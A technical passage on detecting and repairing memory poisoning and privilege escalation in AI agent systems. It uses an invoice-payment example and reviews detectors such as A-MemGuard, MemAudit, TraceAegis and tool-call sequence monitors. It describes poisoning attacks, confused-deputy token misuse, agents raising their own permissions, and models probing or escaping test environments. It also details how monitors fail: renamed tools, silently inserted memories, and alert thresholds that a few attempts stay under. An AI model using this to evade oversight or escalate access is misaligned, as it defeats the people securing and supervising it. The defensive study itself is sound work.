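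MemShield made 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that judges every entry, but this reduction depends heavily on the share of poisoned batches, which was two-thirds in the test data. In the published algorithm, a batch skips the judge only if the metadata features flag it. If 1% of batches were poisoned and the features flagged 5% of the clean ones, the reduction would be only about 6%.

The detection rate also rises with the number of planted entries a search returns, from 73% with two to 93% with three and 100% with four or more. The rate was 87% when the timing signal was suppressed, 73% when the writer signal was suppressed, and 47% when all three signals were suppressed.

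MemShield does not cover batches with only one poisoned entry, because a single entry cannot form a pattern. The letter from the paper supplier produces such a batch.

### Innocent entries with the same pattern

Suppose an employee saves four notes from one meeting with the supplier, and the payment agent later retrieves all four. All six pairs of notes are close in time, so the time feature is 1. One person wrote them all, so the writer feature is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. All four share a context tag, so the context feature is also 1. Each value is higher than in the sandwich example, and all the learned weights are positive, so the notes would score above 0.91 and MemShield would flag them.

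Many memory systems routinely create such batches. A system that extracts several facts from a conversation may save them within seconds under the same session tag. Importing a spreadsheet of supplier details has the same effect. If the reader agent writes nearly everything in the invoice system's memory, the writer feature will be 0.75 for almost every batch of four.

The false-positive rate of 9.6% is a poor guide to these cases because the test datasets contained general-knowledge questions and computer code. Their clean batches had an average coordination index of about 0.18, compared with 0.74 for coordinated poison. A company could set the threshold on its own clean batches instead, but if those include many meeting notes, the threshold might rise so far that a batch like the sandwich example would pass.

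Recording each document's sender as the writer, rather than the reader agent that saved it, would probably help more than changing the threshold. The writer feature would again distinguish one outside source from many. An investigator could also quickly close an alert on the four meeting notes after tracing them to an employee who attended.

### Comparing the conclusions that memories support

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare what the retrieved memories lead the agent to do. Their method works as follows:

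1. For each retrieved memory, a language model explains how that memory alone would answer the question. It then reduces the explanation to a short chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
2. An LLM judge reads all the paths and writes a consensus plan.
3. The judge compares each path with the plan. If a path is inconsistent, the system withholds the memory behind it.
4. The system saves the rejected path in a separate store of "lessons". If the agent later proposes a plan that resembles a lesson, it has to revise the plan.

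Suppose the payment agent retrieves records of three past payments to 4471 and one false entry listing 9038. Three paths lead to 4471 and one to 9038, so the judge rejects the false entry. If the supplier really had changed banks, the rejected path would become a lesson that could lead the agent to avoid the right account next time.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on an agent that answers questions about medical records. They poisoned its memory with AgentPoison, the trigger-phrase attack from the MEMSAD tests. Each cell shows the result without a defence, then with A-MemGuard. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods.

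| Agent's model and retrieval method | Attack success at retrieval | Attacker's final goal achieved | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

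The study's headline claim that attack success fell by over 95% is consistent with the retrieval column. But in two of the four set-ups, the attacker still achieved the final goal in more than a third of cases. Against MINJA, another attack from those tests, A-MemGuard reduced average attack success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

The comparison works better with more retrieved memories. In one set-up, the attacker's final success rate fell from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight. A single memory has nothing to be compared with, so when *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, it skipped the check in such cases but did not treat the record as safe.

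Writing a path for each memory takes many model calls. Token use rose from about 3,600 to 7,800 in the medical-records test. *MEMSAD* (2026) points out that this computation is repeated for every query and grows with the number of retrieved entries, whereas scoring an entry when it is written takes about 2 milliseconds and is done only once. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, which compares embeddings of the paths, but even at its best threshold the attacker succeeded in 72.3% of cases.

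### Results from other researchers

Wei and colleagues report attack success and accuracy, but not how many harmless memories their method, A-MemGuard, rejects. Rejecting too many can lower the agent's accuracy. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that in a test without attacks, A-MemGuard lowered the share of correct answers from 50.2% to 38.1%. In the same study, it cut attack success on MPBench from 26.7% to 13.1%.

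Results also vary by model and task. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AgentPoison tests with newer models. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker achieved the final goal.

| Agent's model | Task | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Medical records | 100% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General-knowledge questions | 60.0% | 7.0% |
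| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Medical records | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-knowledge questions | 80.0% | 62.0% |

The method worked well on one task for each model, but the task differed between models. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival defence, so they had less reason to tune A-MemGuard carefully. They found that it used about 7,500 tokens per query, which agrees with the original measurement.

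Sharma got a better result with a simplified version, which compares the agent's answer with the model's answer without memory and uses the latter if they differ. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Sharma's own combination of signatures and voting. The questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model could not have known from training, so the comparison always flagged the attacker's answer. It might flag correct answers from memory just as often. In the invoice system, for example, the model does not know the supplier's account number without memory, so this version might withhold 4471 as readily as 9038.

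### Working back from a bad outcome

After a wrong payment, an investigator has evidence that none of these detectors had: a known failure. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use it to estimate which entries were responsible. Their method first removes one retrieved memory, repeats the search and runs the agent again. The influence score of memory m is

influence(m) = harm with m − harm without m,

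where harm is 1 if the agent produces the bad outcome and 0 if it does not. If there are several failures, MemAudit adds up the scores.

The second score looks for structural outliers, meaning entries that contradict others on the same subject. For each entry, it adds up

contradiction(m) = Σ w(m, n) × similarity(m, n)

over the neighbouring entries n, where a language-inference model supplies the weight w for the degree of contradiction. MemAudit rescales both scores and combines them:

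total = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × contradiction.

It then removes the entries with the highest totals. Suppose the payment agent retrieved three entries before paying 9038, and the first two contradict each other.

| Entry removed | Account paid in the rerun | Influence | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account is 9038 | 4471 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Supplier's account is 4471 | 9038 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
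| Supplier allows 30 days to pay | 9038 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contradiction score cannot show which account is false, because a contradiction counts equally against both entries. The rerun separates them.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on memories poisoned by MINJA, with one agent answering multiple-choice questions and another shopping on a simulated website. Poison made up 20% of the first agent's memory and 15% of the second's. On GPT-4o, removing the suspected entries reduced attack success from 83.3% to 0% for the shopping agent. For the question-answering agent, they also tried simpler ways of choosing what to remove:

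| Method of choosing entries | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|
| No removal | 70% |
| Random | 74% |
| Most frequently retrieved | 67% |
| Most contradictory to similar entries | 58% |
| Contradiction score alone | 46% |
| Influence score alone | 32% |
| MemAudit | 0% |

MemAudit and the three simplest methods removed the same number of entries, so the improvement came from choosing better which entries to remove. But the results are very sensitive to the weight on influence. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6, attack success after removal was 34%, and with 0.8 it was 29%. A company could not assume that 0.6 is the best weight for its own memory. For the model DeepSeek with 20% poison, the study also reports 10% in one test and 0% in another.

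The method fails when poisoning is denser. When Tan and colleagues raised the share of poison from 20% to 25%, the attack success rate after the audit rose from 0% to between 40% and 70%, depending on the model. For the shopping agent, it rose from 0% at 15% poison to at least 80% at 24%.

This can happen in the invoice example if the memory holds two false entries with 9038 and one true entry with 4471. Removing either false entry leaves the other, so the agent still pays 9038 and each false entry has an influence of 0. The true entry contradicts both false ones, while each false entry contradicts only the true one. If all contradictions have equal weight, the totals after rescaling are 0.4 for the true entry and 0.2 for each false one, so MemAudit would remove the true entry first. Removing groups of entries in the reruns could expose the two copies, but the number of possible groups grows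 quickly with the number of entries.

Auditing adds no overhead during normal work. After an incident, auditing ten wrong payments with five retrieved memories each would take 50 reruns, and the company would have to run them with a payment tool that cannot move money. Computing the contradiction scores requires only an ordinary graphics card with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. The method needs a log of what the agent retrieved, or a way to repeat the search, and it cannot help with failures nobody has noticed.

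Tan and colleagues measure MemAudit's success by whether the attack still works. To calculate a false-positive rate, they would also have to count the harmless entries that MemAudit removed along with the poisoned ones.

### Removing an entry and everything derived from it

Some memory systems make it difficult to delete a known bad entry. *memorywire* notes that one, Cognee, does not reveal its record identifiers when software adds a memory, so outside software cannot delete a single record. The memorywire format hides a deleted entry by default and keeps the audit trail, with permanent deletion as an option for privacy requests. Hiding the entry is better after an attack, because investigators may need it as evidence or may find that it was harmless.

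In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could repair a poisoned memory after a neutral request that did not identify the bad entry. They counted a repair as successful only if the malicious content was gone or harmless and every required benign memory remained. They checked the store itself because an agent's claim to have deleted something is weak evidence. Agents succeeded in 56.1% of poisoned cases, and changing the memory system altered this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

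The poison may also have spread beyond the original entry. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where a search returns the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where later writes copy the poison into new entries or previously harmless ones. In the six weeks between the letter and the payment, the invoice agents might have copied 9038 into a monthly summary and a saved payment procedure. Deleting the original entry would leave both copies in the store.

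*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that a rollback cover summaries and other derived content. It adds that a rollback is complete only for the derived content that someone has found. Recording each entry's parents, as MemLineage does, makes this content much easier to find. The company could delete the procedure and rebuild the summary from its remaining sources. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that found content left behind after incomplete deletions and called verified forgetting an open problem.

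If the links between entries are missing, the company can restore a copy of the whole memory from before the letter arrived. This removes every entry derived from the letter, but also six weeks of legitimate entries. Tan and colleagues suggest this kind of rollback when poisoned entries are too dense for MemAudit. The company could also withhold everything derived from outside content. In *SAFE-Mem*, this reduced attack success to 2.7% on GPT-5.6-terra, but the agent could then recall only 9.6% of what it should have remembered.

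Liu and colleagues propose a more gradual repair for entries that are only suspected. Their system, DREAM, gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight in every search. In each maintenance cycle, a suspicious entry's weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ), with λ = 0.4 × (1 + 10 × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness).

The constants are the best settings from one of their tests. If the false entry has a suspicion score of 0.5 and no record of usefulness, λ is 2.4, and one cycle reduces the entry's weight from 1 to 0.09. Its retrieval score in the earlier example would then fall from 0.99 to 0.09, far below the true entry's 0.95. If the entry later proves sound and useful, its weight can rise again.

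DREAM reduced AgentPoison's final success rate to between 0% and 3.7% in the tests with newer models. It scores each entry's suspiciousness by adding random noise to the entry's embedding and measuring how much the embedding's relationships change. Entries with 4471 and 9038 would have almost the same embedding, so they might both lose weight or both keep it. Innocent entries can lose weight too, because the published rule restores only those whose usefulness passes a minimum. An unsuspicious entry with no record of usefulness keeps 67% of its weight after one cycle and 14% after five.

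These repairs don't bring back the money, so the company still has to ask its bank to recall the transfer. The company can check the repaired memory by giving the payment agent the same invoice again, with real transfers disabled. If the agent still chooses 9038, a copy of the false number probably remains in the store.

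## Detecting abnormal sequences of tool calls

Security researchers looked for intrusions in sequences of recorded actions long before AI agents existed. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues collected the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) that programs make in normal use, and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of a break-in. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, applies the same principle to an agent's trajectory, the ordered record of its tool calls in one session.

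In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues point out that traditional software largely follows fixed program logic, whereas agents rely on probabilistic models and choose their tools as they go. A baseline of trajectories therefore has to cover several legitimate ways of doing the same task.

### Scoring a trajectory of five calls

Suppose the payment agent's last 1,000 payments involved no tampering and followed three patterns.

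| Payment | Calls, in order | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Read approval, search memory, check balance, make transfer, log payment | 900 |
| Small | Read approval, search memory, make transfer, log payment | 80 |
| Large | Read approval, search memory, check balance, make transfer, check balance, log payment | 20 |

In a new run, the agent reads the approval, searches its memory, makes the transfer, checks the balance and logs the payment. These five calls contain three sequences of three consecutive calls. The first also occurs in small payments and the last in large ones, but the middle one (search memory, make transfer, check balance) is new. The mismatch rate is therefore one in three, or 33%.

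The result depends on the sequence length. All four pairs of neighbouring calls occur somewhere in the baseline, so a detector that compares pairs would find nothing unusual. Both sequences of four calls are new, which gives a mismatch rate of 100%. Comparing longer sequences reveals more unusual orders but requires a larger baseline, because more harmless runs will contain a sequence the company has never recorded.

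A second method takes into account how common each step is. The transition probability P(b | a) is the share of cases in which call b came next after call a. In the baseline, a balance check followed 920 of the 1,000 memory searches and a transfer followed the other 80, so the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. For a trajectory of n calls, c₁ to cₙ, the anomaly score is

score = −(1/(n − 1)) × Σ ln P(cᵢ₊₁ | cᵢ).

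The new run's four transitions have probabilities of 1, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.021, so its score is 2.57. An ordinary payment scores 0.03, a small one 0.85 and a large one 1.57. A threshold of 2 would flag only the new run, while a threshold of 1 would also flag every large payment, which make up 2% of normal runs. A transition missing from the baseline would have a probability of 0 and make the run's score infinite, so software usually gives such transitions a small positive probability.

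Neither method uses the arguments, the values that an agent passes to a tool. If the payment agent finds the false account number in its memory, it makes the ordinary calls in the ordinary order, and the run scores 0.03. A monitor has to look at the account number itself. Suppose the company has paid the paper supplier 40 times, always to 4471. A simple score for the account is

score = −ln((earlier payments to this account + 1) / (all earlier payments to this supplier + 2)),

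where the added numbers keep the probability of a new account above 0. Account 4471 scores 0.02 and account 9038 scores 3.74, as would a genuine new account.

### Learning the normal order and its conditions

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, check both the order of calls and their arguments. Their system needs only the tool calls and responses that pass through a gateway, and works as follows:

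1. It assigns each tool to a level, based on the order of calls in normal trajectories. Tools that agents use in either order can share a level.
2. It splits each trajectory into units that follow the levels. If a clinic's agent consults orthopaedics and then psychiatry for one patient, this gives one unit for each department, and the order of the two no longer matters.
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit. For example, pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics.
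4. The system flags a new trajectory if it contains an unfamiliar unit or if a unit's conditions do not hold.

An agent can fail by calling tools in the wrong order, such as consulting a department before looking up the symptoms. Even if the order is familiar, it can fail by making a call under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

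Liu and colleagues tested the system on a clinic agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal trajectories for each agent. Half the abnormal trajectories had an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order that did not suit the case. The published precision and accuracy imply that each test included about 300 normal trajectories and produced the false-positive rates below.

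| Model used by TraceAegis | Detection rate, clinic | False-positive rate, clinic | Detection rate, purchasing | False-positive rate, purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3% | 93.3% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 8% | 93.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7% | 9% | 93.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 16% | 86.3% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 36% | 71.3% | 22% |

Without the learned rules, DeepSeek-V3 detected 77.7% of the abnormal clinic trajectories and flagged about 5% of the normal ones. The rules therefore improved its detection without causing more false alarms. GPT-OSS-120B also detected 77.7% without the rules, but adding them raised its false-positive rate from about 2% to 8%.

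Splitting the trajectories made the largest difference. Without it, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.95 to 0.50. The language model then had to summarise whole trajectories at once, and in one example it merged the rules for three medical departments and left out part of them.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's vulnerability-detection agent, which normally verifies its findings before writing a report. In one attack, instructions hidden in a file made the agent write the report first. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such attacks on the sequence of calls (94.3%), but the researchers give no false-positive rate for this test.

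A transfer to account 9038 resembles the benchmark's familiar but unsuitable trajectories. TraceAegis would flag it only if the learned conditions linked each supplier to an account. An attack that gets into the baseline could also cause lasting damage, because the system never discards a learned relation between tools.

### Why a memory search has to come first

Leong looked for a sequence of tool calls that memory poisoning might be unable to avoid. In the main tests, the agent's memory contains a false rule about where to send emails, including an outside address. The agent can list the names of its stored facts, but it sees the address only if it calls a recall tool. If the address is available nowhere else, the agent has to make that call before it can send the email, so a complete log will show a retrieval followed by a send.

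To generalise this, Leong draws a session as a graph of memory writes, retrievals, processing steps and actions, with links showing where information flows. The log is certain to contain a retrieval before the harmful action if

every path from the poisoned entry to the action includes at least one logged retrieval.

The guarantee no longer holds if even one path lacks a logged retrieval. The log also records events and their times but not the links between them. If the payment agent searches its memory and then makes a transfer, the order alone does not show whether the account number came from that search.

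Leong examined 289 successful attacks in eight sets of tests where the condition held, and a retrieval came first in every one. The tests covered four models, two ways of searching memory (by exact name and by meaning) and two harmful actions (sending an email and sharing a document). Leong acknowledges that the result follows nearly from logic alone, so the tests mainly confirm that the systems behaved as expected from the argument.

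The 289 attacks are also weaker statistical evidence than they seem, because they came from only 87 different scenarios, and repeated attacks in the same scenario tend to go the same way. If there are no exceptions in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of exceptions is

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²).

The largest set had 62 successful attacks in 33 scenarios. Its upper limit is 5.8% when counting attacks and 10.4% when counting scenarios. Leong had set a target of 10% in advance, and none of the eight sets met it by the stricter scenario count. In the document-sharing tests, the prompt also told agents to check their stored rules, which made a retrieval more likely.

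### When the framework inserts memories silently

In many systems, the framework (the software around the agent) searches the memory and adds the results to the prompt, so a false memory can influence the agent without any retrieval appearing in the tool-call log. Leong compared this design with one in which the agent retrieves memories through tool calls, testing both on GPT-4.1. The detector relies mainly on whether a retrieval comes before a send.

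| How the memory reached the agent | Successful attacks | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called a logged recall tool | 39 of 60 | 39 |
| The framework inserted it | 57 of 60 | 0 |

The figure is zero because the agents in the second row had no memory tool to call. The test shows that attacks can succeed in such a system, but not that silent insertion makes them more likely to succeed, because the two set-ups also used different software and gave the agents different tools.

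Leong first interpreted similar results as agents choosing to skip the search when the information was already in the prompt, but withdrew this explanation after a later experiment contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the false rule in all 108 trials when it was in both the prompt and the memory store, and in none of 108 when it was only in the prompt. GPT-4.1 gave the same results. The earlier tests had shown no retrievals because the store contained no false rule to retrieve.

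Silent insertion left a trace in some tests because the agent had called a tool to save the false rule, so a detector could look for a save followed by a send. This check flagged 24 of 28 successful attacks that left a save but no retrieval in the log, but it also flagged 22 of 33 innocent sessions. It flagged none of the 53 successful attacks that left neither a save nor a retrieval in the log.

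### Logging retrieval as its own event

The company can restore the missing trace by having the framework log its own searches. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, a span is the basic record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list `retrieval` separately from `execute_tool`, which covers ordinary tool calls. If the framework records a retrieval span when it searches the memory, the log again shows a search before the transfer. The detector then has to read these spans as well as the tool calls.

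| Information in a retrieval span | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| That a retrieval took place | Required |
| Which data source the software searched | Required where applicable |
| Identifiers and relevance scores of the results | Opt-in |
| Text of the query | Opt-in, with a warning about sensitive information |

With only the required information, the company could see that its software searched the memory before paying the supplier, but not that the search returned the entry with 9038. If the company also records the identifiers, an investigator can look up the entry and trace it to the letter. Leong warns that such logs create a new store of sensitive data, so the company has to decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

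OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* are still in development, so details may change. They have moved to their own repository, and TrueFoundry, an AI software vendor, says they now cover memory operations too.

Consistent tool names matter because Leong's detector ignores unrecognized names. It flagged none of 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 in which the memory tool had a different name, and none of 13 on GPT-4o. After Leong mapped the new name to the old one, it flagged 86.8% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. An update that renames a tool could therefore disable the detector without warning. TraceAegis, by contrast, would probably flag every run that uses the renamed tool, because its baseline contains no such runs.

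Logging retrievals also cannot show whether an agent acted on what it retrieved. In another of Leong's tests, the framework inserted a poisoned record of past work in all 360 trials. The agent acted on the record in all 60 trials where it wrote a meeting follow-up and in none of the 60 where it wrote a compliance report.

### Innocent agents also search before they act

A sequence that occurs in every attack is useful for detection only if it is uncommon in sessions without an attack. Leong tested this with 4,160 attack-free sessions. Agents running on 13 models had to send their team a status email, and in most sessions the memory held a few harmless facts, such as meeting times and deadlines. The instructions required the agent to consult its memory in half of the sessions and made this optional in the rest.

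The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which consulting memory was optional and 57.6% of those in which it was required. These are averages over all 13 models, whose habits differed greatly:

| Behaviour in innocent sessions | Examples | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves a fact, then sends | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76–100% |
| Sends without retrieving anything | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 0% |

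Some other models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, did not send the email, so their sessions give no information about false alarms. Among innocent sessions, the detector flagged exactly those in which a retrieval came before a send. Its false-positive rate therefore measured how often agents consult their memory before acting, which their developers usually want them to do. The payment agent in the invoice system has to look up the supplier's account before each transfer, so a rule based on this sequence would flag every payment.

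Even for a single model, the rate depends on the memory tool. GPT-4.1 never retrieved a fact before sending when it had to request facts by exact name, but did so in 82.5% of innocent sessions when it could search by meaning. Developers who switch from exact-name lookup to search by meaning could therefore go from no false alarms to false alarms in most sessions.

The false-positive rate can also change when the developers have changed nothing. Leong ran a test of innocent document sharing with GPT-4o twice in September 2026. The rate was 30.6% in the first run and 0.7% in the second, because the agent had almost stopped completing the task. Leong had not recorded which version of the model the provider was running, so the reason for the agent's change in behavior is unknown.

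The sequence also does not reliably show whether an attack has succeeded. In 20 trials each, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always retrieved the false rule before sending, but never sent anything to the attacker. GPT-5.1 produced the sequence in 99.2% of trials and sent data to the attacker in 62.5%. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.03.

Leong concludes that a retrieval followed by a send is a precondition for this kind of attack, not evidence of malice. At a 1% attack prevalence, the detector's precision would be at most 3.85%, even with the lower of the two average false-positive rates.

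### Checking the recipient as well

Restricting alerts to cases where the email goes to somebody outside the organisation removed every false alarm in the 4,160 innocent sessions, but only because all the emails in those sessions went to colleagues.

Leong then gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 innocent tasks that required an email to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of them.

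| Rule for raising an alert | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| External recipient | 76 of 76 | 53 of 53 | 129 of 129 (100%) |
| Retrieval before sending, and an external recipient | 38 of 76 | 20 of 53 | 58 of 129 (45%) |

The 100% follows from the choice of tasks, since every recipient was external. The 45% is more informative, but the combined rule does not test whether an email is legitimate. It left the other 55% unflagged only because the agent had sent those emails without a retrieval.

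The recipient check would be no more useful in the invoice system, because every supplier's account is outside the company. Checking the account number against the approved supplier register would be more useful, but Leong's detector does not check argument values. Leong expects better precision to require checks on an agent's content or intent, but did not test any.

### Why an AUROC of 0.99 was misleading

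Leong's detector had an AUROC of 0.990. It uses a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its inputs are 19 features of each trajectory, such as the number of retrievals and whether a retrieval came before a send. The data came from 2,520 sessions with nine models.

All 2,520 sessions involved poisoned memory, and the attack succeeded in 1,919 and failed in 601. The AUROC was therefore the probability that a successful attack scored higher than a failed one. It did not measure how sessions without an attack scored, so a company that took it as a measure of how well attacks were recognised would have expected far fewer false alarms than it got.

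Failed attacks were also unusually easy to separate from successful ones. In 320 of the 601 failures, a defence had removed the recall tool, so the agent could not make the call that the detector mainly relies on. The number of emails the agent sent, another important feature, is partly a result of the attack succeeding. A single rule that flagged any session with a retrieval before a send already had an AUROC of 0.956.

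The data had little variety too. The 19 features occurred in only 22 combinations, and the outcome never varied within 20 of them. Leong replaced the random forest with a lookup table that stored each combination's usual outcome in the training data, and the AUROC was again 0.990. The table did so well because 99.88% of the test sessions had the same features as a session in the training data. When Leong tested the table on combinations missing from the training data, its accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same as always predicting that the attack succeeded.

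Leong also split the data so that no combination of model and defence appeared in both the training and test data. The random forest's AUROC then fell to 0.907. This is a fairer estimate of how well it separates successful attacks from failed ones, but it still doesn't measure how well it handles innocent sessions.

### What the latest version withdraws

An earlier version of Leong's study recommended the detector as a first filter, followed by a check on recipients, and estimated that this would avoid 42% to 75% of the more expensive content inspections. The latest version withdraws the recommendation because the recipient check did not make the alerts reliable. The estimate covered only the savings, which are little help if most alerts are false. Summaries based on the earlier version may still repeat the advice.

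Leong has also withdrawn the detection rate of 90.1% and false-positive rate of 23.0% reported for newer commercial models. The published files contain neither the data nor a program to reproduce these figures, and Leong no longer claims that the detector transfers to those models.

The sequence may still help an investigator after a wrong payment. If every memory search is logged and none came before the transfer, the false account number probably reached the agent some other way, such as through an altered message. If a search did come first, the investigator has to check which entries it returned and whether the agent used them.

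## Counting privilege-escalation attempts

An ordinary-looking sequence of tool calls can include a call that the agent is not permitted to make. If the reader agent in the invoice system, which only handles incoming documents, tries to make a bank transfer, the payment service should refuse. The refusal may be the first sign that a document or a false memory has changed what the agent is trying to do.

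An agent attempts privilege escalation when it tries to use or obtain permissions beyond those granted for its task. A company must decide which events qualify before it can count these attempts.

### What belongs in the count

| Class of attempt | Example in the invoice system | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refused call outside the granted scope | The reader agent calls the bank-transfer tool | A refusal |
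| Request for new credentials | The purchasing agent asks for a token that works on the payment service | A refusal or a new token |
| Use of another agent's authority | The reader agent makes a transfer with the payment agent's token | Often a successful call |
| Change to the agent's own permissions | The payment agent raises its own transfer limit | A refusal or a changed setting |

A program that counts only refusals will miss the successful attempts in the last three rows, which are the most dangerous ones.

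Identity and privilege abuse ranks third on the list of agent risks that OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 specialists. The Nexus Guard, in *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, explains that agents inherit authority from people or other services, and gives OWASP's example of a privileged agent that shares its full credentials with a less privileged one. The security vendor PointGuard AI, in its summary *OWASP ASI03*, also lists fake agents with names such as "Admin Helper", and the "confused deputy", where one agent gets a more privileged agent to act for it.

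Confused-deputy attempts are hard to count. If the reader agent persuades the payment agent to make a transfer, the log shows a permitted call by the payment agent with its own token. The attempt is visible only if the log also records which agent started the request.

Many refusals have causes other than escalation, such as an expired token or a tool set up with the wrong role. Web services usually return a 401 if the caller has no valid credentials and a 403 if the credentials are valid but don't permit the action. Counting only 403s therefore excludes most expired tokens, though not every service follows this convention. A misconfigured tool can also produce a 403, so the company has to compare each refusal with the permissions it meant to grant. If the purchasing agent's task includes reading orders and the order database refuses access, the configuration is probably wrong.

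The log therefore needs these fields, for successful calls as well as refused ones:

| Log field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Agent, task and session | A separate count for each agent and task |
| Permissions granted for the task | Separating calls outside the scope from misconfigured tools |
| Tool, action and target | Separating a refused transfer from a refused file search |
| Result and reason code | Separating missing permission from an expired token |
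| Identifier, owner and expiry time of the credential | Finding borrowed tokens |
| Original requester and any agents in between | Finding confused deputies |
| An identifier shared by all retries | Counting ten retries of one call as one attempt |

The log should contain an identifier for each credential and never the credential itself, or anyone who can read the log could use it.

### The detectors Google offers

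Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for agents that run on Google's servers. In Google's cloud, a service account is the identity a program uses, and a project is a container for a group of resources. The following detectors are the most directly related to escalation.

| Event | Default severity | Log it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusals as an agent attempts changes across several services | Medium | Administrator activity |
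| Unauthorised call to an outside project | Low | Administrator activity |
| Agent inspects its own permissions, with authorisation | Low | Access to permission data |
| Agent inspects its own permissions, without authorisation | High | Access to permission data |
| Agent creates a token for another service account | Low | Access to permission data |
| Agent uses delegation to get a token from a more privileged account | Low | Access to permission data |

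The overview does not give the number of refusals that triggers the first alert. A refused bank transfer would probably not count towards it, because the refusal would be in the payment service's log, not Google's. The company would have to count those refusals itself.

Most of the token events have a low severity, probably because legitimate software also creates tokens for other accounts. The overview calls this kind of token generation "suspicious", but a later Google Cloud list drops that word from the names of all four token detectors. The later list also adds detectors for permission changes. One detects when somebody gives an agent the token creator role, which lets it create tokens for other accounts, and another detects when an agent grants a sensitive role.

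### Alerting on the first event or on a count

The company can raise an alert the first time an agent does something that has no innocent explanation, since waiting for a second case would only give an attacker more time. In the invoice system, for example, no task requires the payment agent to raise its own transfer limit or the reader agent to use the payment agent's token.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a rule at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A classifier flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. A single flagged attempt is enough to block the call, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also found that models had made use of mistakes in how staff set up test environments. An alert about unexpected internet access can therefore be correct even if the cause is a connection that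 an engineer forgot to close.

The expected number of false alarms from a first-event rule is

false alarms per day = number of agents × innocent events per agent per day.

If an innocent event of this kind happens once in 10,000 agent-days, a company with 500 agents will get one false alarm every 20 days. The rate depends on the agents' jobs. An agent that manages staff accounts changes permissions all day, so a rule that works for the payment agent would be useless for it.

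A single refused call is more ambiguous, because the agent may have guessed the wrong folder or picked the wrong tool from a long list. The company can set an alert for when such refusals exceed a certain count or rate.

### How many refusals are too many?

Suppose each of 500 agents makes 2,000 tool calls a day, and services refuse 0.1% of these calls for innocent reasons. Each agent then has an average of λ = 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 innocent refusals a day. If refusals are independent and the rate is constant, the number on a given day follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k refusals as

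P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!.

The probabilities of 0 to 5 refusals add up to 98.34%, so an agent has six or more on 1.66% of days. Across 500 agents, that is 500 × 0.0166 ≈ 8.3 false alarms a day. The table also shows the chance of an alert if an attacker causes one or two extra refusals.

| Alert at | False alarms a day | Chance of an alert, one extra refusal | Chance of an alert, two extra refusals |
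|---|---|---|---|
| 6 refusals | 8.3 | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| 7 refusals | 2.3 | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| 8 refusals | 0.55 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

An attacker who needs only one or two attempts will almost always go undetected. Any alert would come only because the agent happened to have several innocent refusals on the same day. The rule is more useful against an agent that tries many tools in turn, because eight extra refusals would raise an alert at any of the three settings.

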